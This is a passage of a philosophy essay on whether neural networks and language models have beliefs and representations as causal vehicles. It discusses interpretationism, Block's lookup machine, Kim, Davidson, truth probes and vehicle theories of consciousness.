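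Cummins denies that even this last program believes it should move its queen early. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it only carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. For Cummins, a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. An interpretationist could reply that this assumes the disputed claim that a belief must be an item inside the system.

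Even so, the programs would behave differently from one another if circumstances changed. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against opponents who ignored the centre, while the one with the instruction would still bring it out. Attributing the belief lets us predict what all of them usually do, but not what would make them stop doing it.

### Whether a real pattern is a cause

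Dennett doesn't think that interpreters invent beliefs. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Five cells in a certain arrangement, called a glider, reappear one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, although gliders aren't part of the game's rules. Anyone who knows this can predict, without calculating what each cell does, that an unobstructed glider will move 100 cells along the diagonal in 400 steps.

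A glider is plausibly a cause, because it occupies particular cells at each step, and if we removed it, whatever it was about to hit would survive. The program's belief about its queen is a weaker candidate. The pattern that supports the belief consists of moves spread over many games, and a pattern made up of moves can't also produce them. An interpretationist should therefore say that the program's calculations cause each move, and that the belief explains what the moves have in common.

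Dennett also allowed that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which interpreter was right. A realist about vehicles would expect the system's inner workings to settle at least some of these disagreements.

### Inferring a language model's beliefs from its answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist standard into an experiment. They gave language models cases about an unknown fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, was the werewolf. In each case they used 16 prompts to ask for probabilities, decisions and bets. They tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as how strongly the model believed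 the answer was yes.

For a decision about whether to act, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of α and β depend on the question. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model acts 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is ⅓, and 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. The equation matters because it restricts what z can do. A single number with no restrictions could encode any behaviour at all, but here a stronger belief must always make the model more likely to act.

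Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put the most capable models' answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of z did not detectably improve the predictions. So by the interpretationist standard, the most capable models have beliefs about these cases, but Smolin and Wilder don't say whether that standard is correct or whether beliefs need a particular kind of inner state.

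A realist will want to explain the agreement among the answers by a shared inner state. But the model answered the prompts separately, so no single activation pattern caused all 16 answers. The model may have formed the same type of state each time, or it may have reached compatible answers in different ways, and z would be the same in both cases. Swapping activations between runs could help decide which happened. If copying one direction from a run on a sick patient into runs on a healthy one shifted all the answers as a higher z predicts, that direction would be a good candidate for the vehicle.

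Some of what determines the belief may also be in the text the model writes. In another test, two models wrote out their reasoning before giving a probability. For a given case, about half the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning the model happened to write. This raises the question of what has the belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist calls a belief, except that Chalmers stipulates the definition rather than proposing it as a theory of belief. So quasi-beliefs don't need vehicles, but only because Chalmers defines them that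 way.

Chalmers places an AI system's lasting beliefs in its network's weights and its current judgements in the network's activity. He points out that finding a concept in the network is not enough to identify a belief or goal, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. The same direction might carry "earthquake" in both cases, and the difference would then lie in how the rest of the network used it.

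### Belief as a set of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is having a certain set of dispositions to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that a shop closes on Mondays tends to stay away on Mondays, to say it's closed if asked, and to feel surprised if the lights are on. If a person has only some of these dispositions, there may be no simple answer to whether they have the belief. Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, "belief*", that avoids the question of whether the believer is conscious.

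Several of the weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested seem to be in this intermediate position. A bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking, on average, whenever the probability of illness is above ⅓. But these models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet than when it described the same choice in other terms. A dispositionalist can say that such a model has part of what it takes to believe that the patient is probably ill. They don't need to look for a stored sentence, and they can agree with Ramsey and colleagues that all of a network's beliefs share the same weights without concluding that it has no beliefs.

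On this view, what causes behaviour depends on what a disposition is. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* recounts Gilbert Ryle's position that brittleness is just the fact that something breaks easily and does not cause the breaking. If beliefs are like that, only the network's weights and activity cause its answers, and when we explain an answer by citing a belief, we are saying that the answer was typical rather than a fluke. Other philosophers identify a disposition with the physical structure responsible for it, such as the bonds in a piece of glass. Beliefs would then be causes, but many of them might share a single structure, perhaps the whole network.

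Neither version specifies which of Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs led him to conclude that the butler was lying, since he had the dispositions that go with both. If he used only one belief, it was because of something that happened in his head at the time.

Block describes another standard objection, that a person's dispositions to behave depend on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take a cone they think is full of axle grease. This defeats any attempt to define a desire purely by behaviour. It is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel, who isn't trying to define each mental state without mentioning others.

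### Representation as a useful fiction

A *fictionalist* about neural representation thinks that nothing in the brain is literally about anything, but that it is still useful to say things like "this cell represents the rat's location". On this view, such statements are like saying that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, which is correct in a sense even though he never existed. Mark Sprevak examines fictionalism in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013). The view is appealing because nobody would have to explain how a physical state can be about something, and scientists could go on talking as they do.

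On the fictionalist view, the cells still cause the rat's behaviour, and only their content is fictional. A fictionalist can therefore accept clusters and directions as causes, as long as we describe them without saying what they are about. The view is close to Egan's claim that content is only a gloss.

One of Sprevak's two objections is that fictionalism doesn't really avoid the problem of explaining representation. The problem might return because there are facts about what is true in a fiction, such as that Holmes lives in London and not in Paris. Rules for deciding which cell represents which place "in the fiction" would look a lot like a theory of content. People who engage in a fiction also have thoughts about it, and those thoughts seem to represent things. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon treats the whole idea of an inner world of representations as a useful fiction. His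 view faces a similar charge, since make-believe is itself a mental state, but Toon argues that the view can survive this.

Sprevak also objects that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. If a rat finds its way home because its cells represent where it is, it seems to matter that they really represent it. The fictionalist can answer as Egan answered Bechtel, by citing only what makes the cells fire and what their firing does. Shea could again reply that the dispute is then only about the word "representation".

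*Neural Representations Observed* argues that neural representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. This supports the reality of vehicles better than the reality of content, since electrodes record activity, which fictionalists already accept is real.

Richmond suggests in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that talk of representation may also be useful, whether it is true or fictional, because it helps scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, describe its pin and slot in terms of the Moon's uneven motion across the sky. This gives them a model of how the part moves and shows which feature of the model has to match it. The pin and slot cause the device's behaviour, and Richmond thinks it makes no difference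 here whether they really represent the Moon. He regards his account as realist, and such a model can be right or wrong about how the device works.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take a similar view of machine learning, where "representation" usually just means an internal encoding that a model can use. They object only when researchers draw larger conclusions from it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that large models increasingly treat the same inputs as similar because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models arrange their inputs in the same way, this doesn't settle what their states are about. To settle that, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, their causal role and their contribution to success. A 2026 study also found that much of the reported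 agreement disappeared after accounting for the greater opportunity for coincidence in larger models.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The main objection to interpretationism and dispositionalism is that a system could behave exactly as a thinker would yet have no thoughts. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

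Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, including questions that nobody will ever ask it. But he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliant moves are no evidence of that person's own ability.

Block's machine has a physical state, its place in the list, that determines what it prints, but it has no state that does the same job in different conversations. If the programmers want Aunt Bertha to have grown up in Leeds instead of York, they have to edit every conversation in which it matters, because those replies don't all depend on any single thing in the machine. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would still say that the machine believes she grew up in York. DeVita, in *How Should We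 Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely, and Block's machine is probably the clearest case.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, in reply to Block, that the use of language by Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block had already considered one difference in behaviour, which is that the machine couldn't discuss events that happened after the programmers finished their list. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

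Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, accepts that such a machine has beliefs. In his version, a huge set of spreadsheets replaces someone's brain and controls their body. He argues that beliefs are whatever most directly produces the behaviour that we take as evidence of belief. He thinks this behaviour is most directly produced by the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, and that the wiring in between matters only because it produces that dependence. On this view, beliefs are causes but don't require any particular inner organisation. The weak point is the word "directly", because in the small network the output unit is a more direct cause of what happens next than the hidden layer is, but we need the hidden layer to explain why two different vowels have the same effect.

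David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the lookup machine is static, with everything written down in advance, whereas our thoughts today shape our thoughts tomorrow. Pelczar replies that the machine's earlier states do affect its later ones, since they determine which spreadsheet is open. He adds that if a demon had written down every possible response of his own brain before he was born, he would still have a mind. This seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem with Aunt Bertha's childhood, which was that the replies had no common source. That problem would remain even if nobody had written the replies in advance.

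Another reply is that the machine couldn't exist. Block himself roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because defining intelligence by behaviour is a claim about the concept. But practical limits matter when we interpret real systems. Gemma 3 4B, one of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, has only about four billion weights. It can memorise some replies, but it can't store a separate one for every conversation, so it has to reuse its internal resources. An interpretationist can therefore treat flexible conversation as good evidence of reusable inner states, without making those states part of what belief is. Vehicles would then be necessary in practice, though not necessarily one for each belief.

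Interpretationists could instead add a requirement about inner workings to their definition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks for both internal representations and dispositions to act before deciding whether language models have beliefs. Block would say that adding such a requirement concedes his point.

### An operation in place of a state

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests a position between requiring an inner state for each content and requiring none. The position comes from considering what carries the content "the first pair matches" in the circuit for the equality task. In this circuit, D₁ registers whether the first pair matches, but D₂ computes the answer from all four inputs without using D₁.

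A vehicle for this content should let us change whether the circuit treats the first pair as a match while leaving it sensitive to the second. Suppose the first pair matches, and we try to make the circuit treat it as a mismatch. The circuit should then answer "no" if the second pair matches and "yes" if it doesn't.

| What we change | Answer if the second pair matches | Answer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
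| Nothing | yes | no |
| Set D₁ to 0 | yes | no |
| Set D₂ to 0 | no | no |
| Set D₂ to 1 | yes | yes |
| Set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ report whether the second pair differs | no | yes |

Setting D₁ has no effect, and setting D₂ makes the second pair irrelevant. Only the last change works, and it gives D₁ a new value and D₂ a new rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore think of the vehicle as the operation that puts the circuit into the state of representing the content, not as a set of points in state space. The operation for representing a match sets D₁ to 1 and makes D₂ indicate whether the second pair matches. (The paper presents this as the operation for a mismatch, but under its own mapping it is the one for a match.) If the first pair already matches, this operation changes none of the circuit's answers, and in that sense the circuit already represents the match.

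Rewiring D₂ is a physical event that would cause different answers afterwards, but it doesn't happen when the circuit is running normally, so it can't have caused today's "yes". The only fact about the unaltered circuit is that a certain change would make no difference. Facts like this usually hold because of some ordinary state. For example, painting a door red would make no difference to its colour if it were already red. In the circuit, the operation makes no difference because the first two inputs are the same. That is a physical state that affects the answer, but it belongs to the inputs. A realist could say that the circuit represents the objects and the final answer, and nothing in between.

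Whether that is right depends on what is inside D₂, which the model of the circuit leaves out. An engineer could build D₂ from smaller gates, one of which compares the first pair and sends the result along a wire. The voltage on that wire would be an ordinary vehicle for "the first pair matches". D₂ could instead be a memory chip with no such wire, which stores an answer for each of the 16 possible inputs, like a tiny version of Block's machine. The two designs give the same answers until something breaks. One corrupted entry in the memory chip changes one answer, whereas a comparison wire stuck at 0 changes the answers to all eight inputs in which the first pair matches.

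## Whether network-level states have the same status as mental properties

If beliefs are part of the natural world, neurons realise them much as units realise a cluster. Shea uses this similarity to defend clusters against the exclusion argument, which applies to anything with lower-level realisers. The much bolder claim that a cluster or a direction is the same sort of thing as a belief or an experience needs separate support, although the similarity might suggest it.

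### What the parity argument supports

Shea's defence has roughly these steps:

1. Lower-level physical processes realise human mental states.
2. The activities of units realise clusters.
3. The exclusion argument applies in the same way to anything that lower-level processes realise.
4. So the argument is no more of a problem for clusters than for mental states.

Shea adds that sharing this problem might even count in favour of clusters. The problem arises whenever a type groups many lower-level states together, and any adequate way of sorting a computational system's states into types has to do that. A candidate that avoided the problem would be too specific to be a vehicle type.

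Showing that clusters have the same status as mental properties removes an objection to clusters, but it is weak evidence for them because it gives no reason to prefer them to anything else. The direction (1, 1) has the same problem as clusters, and so does the set of all patterns in which the third decimal digit of unit 1's activity is even, which nobody would propose as a vehicle.

Someone who is sure that clusters cause nothing could also use the comparison to conclude that beliefs cause nothing. Most of us would sooner reject the exclusion argument than deny that thirst makes people reach for a drink, so the comparison gives some reason to think that clusters have effects too. But we can be sure that beliefs have effects without knowing how, and clusters might lack whatever gives beliefs their effects.

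Parity also doesn't make clusters mental. Shea says that his theory doesn't extend to conceptual representation, the kind people build thoughts from. A cluster's content is something like "this is a vowel", but no part of the cluster stands for "this" or for "vowel", so the network can't form new thoughts by recombining such parts.

A cluster corresponds most closely to the brain state that realises a belief, described without its content. In Kim's terms, which Shea borrows, a cluster is a higher-level property of the network, and its content is a higher-order property of the cluster. We usually identify a belief by its content, so a belief about vowels and a belief about tomatoes are different beliefs, even though the vowel and tomato networks have the same cluster.

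### Which side of Kim's line a cluster falls on

Kim doesn't treat all mental properties alike. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues that a mental property can have effects only if it is *functionally reducible*. Kim (2002), in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, lists three steps in such a reduction. The table applies them to the small network, and to pain as it would be if pain were reducible. (Philosophers traditionally use "C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever the real neuroscience turns out to be.)

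| Step | Pain | The "vowel state" |
|---|---|---|
| Define the property by its causes and effects | A state that injury causes and that causes wincing and groaning | A state that vowels cause and that fires the output |
| Find what plays that role | In humans, activity in C-fibres | A sum above 1 |
| Explain how it does so | Neuroscience | Weights of (1, 1) and a threshold of 1 |

Kim thinks that beliefs and desires can be defined by their causes and effects but that feelings can't. His main reason is that one person's experience of red might be like another's experience of green, even though both people stop at red lights and call tomatoes red. A definition by causes and effects would count the two experiences as the same, so it would leave out how they feel.

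We can also invert the small network by replacing every hidden activity with 2 minus that activity and giving the output unit weights of −1 and a threshold of −3. "Cat" now produces (1.1, 1.2) and the consonant produces (1.8, 1.9), so the vowel has the lower activities. The output unit still fires for the same sounds, because its total input is −2.3 for "cat", which is above the threshold, and −3.7 for the consonant, which is below it. The realiser of the vowel state has changed, but the new numbers describe the state completely. So clusters have the same status as beliefs, and by Kim's standard they can have effects.

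According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim thinks that some aspects of experience are reducible, namely the similarities and differences among experiences, and that these matter most for cognition. A driver, for example, needs red and green lights to look different, whatever each of them looks like. The networks that Laakso and Cottrell trained on colours have a similar structure in the distances between their patterns of hidden-unit activity. If Kim is right, such a network could have the part of colour vision that matters most for cognition, but we still wouldn't know whether it experienced anything.

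However, Kim's account of reducible properties gives Shea less than he needs. On that account, the realisers have the causal powers, and a kind such as pain divides into the different kinds that realise it. In the *Précis*, Kim says we can either treat "pain" as a word that picks out no property, or identify the property with a long list of alternatives, "this realiser or that one or that one". He admits that such a property is unprojectible, meaning that what we learn from some instances gives us no reason to expect the same of others. Shea needs vehicle types to be projectible because he wants them to explain how a network copes with new inputs.

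Clusters may have a better claim than pain to be a single kind. Kim also says that if two realisers don't differ in their causal powers, there is no reason to count them as two. When only the adding unit receives input from the hidden layer, nothing downstream responds to the difference between "cat" and "hot", so we can treat a sum above 1 as a single realiser. What we learn about some patterns with a sum above 1 then applies to the others. But across the original network and the inverted one, "the vowel state" is as mixed a kind as Kim takes pain to be across species.

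Melnyk questions Kim's treatment of belief in his review of Kim's *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*. He asks how a functional definition is supposed to make the mental property relevant to what happens, when only the property's instances are identical to physical ones. He also finds Kim's argument for reducing beliefs weak. Kim says it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to a system that functions and behaves exactly as we do, but Melnyk points to possible counterexamples, such as Block's lookup machine and Christopher Peacocke's "Martian marionette", a human body that a computer on Mars operates by radio.

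Kim could answer that Block's machine behaves like a thinker but doesn't function like one, because its inner states don't cause one another in the right ways. This seems a good answer, but it makes having beliefs depend on extensive inner organisation, and a single cluster that turns one output on and off has very little.

### Strict laws

In *Mental Events*, Donald Davidson combined three claims: some mental events interact causally with physical events, causes and effects fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events. The third claim is called the *anomalism of the mental*.

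Davidson thought that these claims, though they look inconsistent, together show that mental events are physical. Suppose a loud bang causes fear. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, some strict law must cover the two events, and it can't be a law about fear. So the fear must have some other property that the law is about. Davidson took this property to be physical, because only physics offers the prospect of a complete system of strict laws.

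Davidson accepted the anomalism of the mental because of how we attribute beliefs. We decide what someone believes partly by asking what would make them reasonable overall, and we may revise one attribution in light of many others. We don't assign a pattern to a cluster this way, because whether 0.9 and 0.8 add up to more than 1 doesn't depend on what would make the network seem sensible. Given the weights, the rule that patterns beyond the line fire the output has no exceptions.

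This is a real difference between clusters and beliefs, but it is easy to exaggerate. The rule is exact for the mathematical network, but a chip that runs the network can malfunction. If stray radiation flips the first bit of the stored total for "cat", 10101010 becomes 00101010, or 0.42, and the output stays off even though the hidden activities still sum to 1.7. So the rule holds for the physical device only if other things are equal, and we need physics to explain the exception.

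Davidson's reason for anomalism applies better to what clusters represent than to how they behave. When researchers say that a network made a mistake, they are choosing a simpler algorithm over one that fits its behaviour perfectly. An interpreter does something similar when they treat an odd remark as a slip of the tongue instead of a strange belief. If Davidson was right, there may be strict rules for how vehicles behave in a given network but none for what they represent.

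### States of a person and states of a part

When Alice believes that her assistant is in the office, the belief belongs to her and not to any part of her brain, although states of her brain make it true that she has it. Vehicles, by contrast, belong to parts, such as a layer or a population of neurons. A part can be in a state that carries content and affects behaviour while the person has no belief with that content.

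In 1978 Stephen Stich called such states *subdoxastic*. In research he used as an example, people found a photographed face more attractive when its pupils were wider, without noticing the pupils. Some state in these people registers pupil size and changes their judgement, but they can't report it or use it to work out, say, that the photographer had dimmed the lights. Stich suggested that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are accessible to consciousness and *inferentially integrated*, meaning that they can combine with almost any of a person's other beliefs to produce new ones.

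The vowel state is very unlike a belief, since it does only one thing. A state that later parts of a network could use for many purposes would be more like one. So beliefs differ from other vehicles partly in what they cause, and researchers can test for this difference by intervention.

Some work on belief in language models depends on such tests. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained to read from a model's activity whether the model took a sentence to be true. The probes did well on sentences like those in their training set but failed on simple negations of them. A state that marked what the model believed should have tracked the truth of the negated sentences more reliably.

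The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions that separated true statements from false ones in models from the LLaMA family. Shifting a model's activity along such a direction could make it treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. They compared several ways of finding the direction, including a very simple one that subtracts the average pattern for false statements from the average for true ones. This method generalised about as well as the others, but the directions it found had larger effects on the model's answers. Elazar and colleagues found the same gap in BERT between how well a property can be detected and how much the model uses it.

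*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists four conditions for an internal state to be like a belief. The state should be accurate, coherent (it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true), uniform across topics, and used by the model. Only the last condition requires the state to play a causal role.

Even a direction that met all four conditions might carry the wrong content for a belief. A model that continues the diary of someone who thinks the Earth is flat has to keep track of what the diarist would assert, and a direction that tracks this could look much like one that tracks truth. Stich's idea of integration suggests a way to tell them apart. Suppose researchers shift a model's activity so that it treats "the library closes on Mondays" as true. If the state is like a belief, the model should also plan a visit for Tuesday, advise someone else not to go on Monday,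 and doubt a story in which a character borrows a book that day. If the model changes only its answer when asked whether the library closes on Mondays, the researchers have found something much narrower than a belief.

### A clock in a plant

A vehicle can cause behaviour in something that has no mind. In 2014 the philosopher Alex Morgan argued that the internal clocks of plants are representations in the sense that neuroscientists use. Light keeps a cycle of chemical changes in a plant's cells in step with day and night, and the plant uses this cycle to time actions such as turning its leaves towards the sun.

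Experiments support the claim that the clock makes a difference. In 2005 Antony Dodd and colleagues grew mutant thale cress, some with fast clocks of about 21 hours and some with slow clocks of about 28, in artificial days of 20 and 28 hours. Plants grew better when the day length roughly matched their own clock. In an ordinary day, a plant with a fast clock prepares for dawn too early, which looks like a simple kind of error. So the clock seems to meet Harding's three conditions of information, use and misrepresentation.

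Thale cress has physical states that carry content and cause its behaviour, but hardly anyone would conclude that it has beliefs. Meeting those conditions is therefore not enough to make a state mental, even when the state is a cluster in a neural network.

Morgan and Gualtiero Piccinini conclude that we need an account of what makes some representations mental. They compare this to explaining life, which biologists did by working out what living things can do and finding the mechanisms responsible, rather than by applying the word "life" to nonliving things. For the mind, one ability to explain is thinking about things that don't exist. No neuron can have the function of tracking centaurs, because there are no centaurs. Morgan and Piccinini suggest that the brain might combine representations of a man's head and torso, a horse's body and how the two fit together. It could have acquired each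 of these representations from real things.

In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) gives an account of basic representation, which covers vehicles that guide an animal's behaviour and can be more or less accurate. He sets consciousness aside and leaves the features of full-blown thought for separate work. These features include thinking about the non-existent, having contents definite enough to express in a sentence, and *referential opacity*. An example of referential opacity is that someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

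The proposal about centaurs is sensible, but combining representations can't be all that is missing. In 2021 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could draw an avocado-shaped armchair from a typed request. If it did so by combining internal states for armchairs and avocados, it did something like what Morgan and Piccinini describe, and few people would say that this alone gave it a mind. Morgan and Piccinini also say that the right mechanisms must process the combined representations, but they leave it largely to neuroscience to identify them. On their approach, a mental state would still be a vehicle with causes and effects, but the system containing it would have to meet stricter requirements on how it is organised.

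### Experience as a pattern of activity

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, defend the view that being the right kind of vehicle *is* enough for conscious experience, the mental property Kim found hardest to place. They hold that a conscious experience is identical to a stable pattern of activity in a network of neurons, a physical state in which all the neurons fire at constant rates for a moment.

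They call this a *vehicle theory* of consciousness. Most of its rivals are *process theories*, on which a state becomes conscious because of what happens to it. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, proposes that many specialised processes in the brain compete to broadcast their messages to all the others, and that we are conscious of the messages that win. On this theory, the same vehicle would carry its content unconsciously if its message lost.

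O'Brien and Opie think that networks make a vehicle theory of consciousness possible. In a conventional computer, stored information does nothing until the program turns it into explicit symbols. A mind that worked this way would need many unconscious symbols, so having explicit symbols couldn't be what made it conscious. In a network, the connection weights both store information and process it, so they can do the unconscious work, and the stable patterns can be the conscious states. The theory also explains why neurons that fire at random in dreamless sleep produce no experience, since they never settle into a stable pattern.

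If the theory is true, parity holds in a very strong form, because an experience and its pattern are one thing. The experience then causes whatever the pattern causes, and Kim's problem about feelings disappears. Kim thinks we have no good reason to believe such identities. As Melnyk reports his argument, adding "this experience is that brain state" to an explanation only lets us redescribe something we have already explained, so the success of the explanation is no evidence for the identity. Melnyk replies that a theory with one kind of state is simpler than one with two, and that simplicity counts as evidence. This is a good reply, but it helps O'Brien and Opie only if experiences and stable patterns always occur together, and their critics deny that they do.

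Velmans (1999) argues that unconscious representations can be well formed and causally active too. In one of the disputed experiments, from 1972, James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played ambiguous sentences into one ear and sentences that hinted at one of the meanings into the other. The hints influenced how listeners paraphrased the ambiguous sentences, although they could report nothing systematic about what they had heard in the second ear. O'Brien and Opie answer that the listeners may have briefly attended to the second ear and then forgotten. They cite later experiments that controlled attention better and found no such effect.

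The answer is reasonable for that experiment, but the theory needs one for every apparent case of an unconscious pattern. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press a button to say whether a number was above or below 5. Just before showing that number, they flashed another one too briefly for anyone to see. The unseen number affected how fast people responded and produced measurable activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands. O'Brien and Opie could say that such brief activity never became stable. But that would only be a way of saving the theory unless they had a measure of stability that doesn't depend on whether the person was conscious of the number.

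Wolters and Phaf (1999) accept that stable states may be necessary for consciousness but deny that they are sufficient. They think experience comes from constructive processing in networks with feedback. The worry about sufficiency is serious because the gut also has large networks of neurons, and if stable firing were enough for consciousness, it is hard to see why those networks would have no experiences.

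O'Brien and Opie say the theory implies that a simulated network has no experiences. A real pattern of activity consists of connected elements, each with a certain amount of some physical property, such as a rate of firing, whereas a computer that simulates the network stores numbers that describe those amounts. They compare the simulated network to a simulated hurricane, which isn't a hurricane. They also point out that simulations run much more slowly than the networks they imitate, but this is a weak argument because it depends on how fast the computer is.

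The way our chip stores activities provides a better argument. When a neuron doubles its firing rate, it produces twice as many spikes per second. When a unit's activity on the chip doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the stored bits change from 00101000 to 01010000. Both strings contain two 1s, so nothing physical has doubled. The chip has a state for each activity, but it doesn't have the physical amounts that O'Brien and Opie care about.

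That doesn't stop the stored bits from causing the output. On this theory, whether a state causes behaviour is a separate question from whether it is conscious. A language model on ordinary chips would have no experiences, however well its internal states explained what it wrote. The same network might have them if it were built from circuits that held each unit's activity as a steady voltage, although both machines would have the same vehicles in Egan's sense and would give the same answers. O'Brien and Opie wrote about networks of neurons and didn't commit themselves to conscious circuits, but nothing in their argument against simulations rules such circuits out. Anyone who finds it incredible that the two machines could differ in consciousness has a reason to prefer a process theory, on which both could be conscious if their vehicles did the right things.
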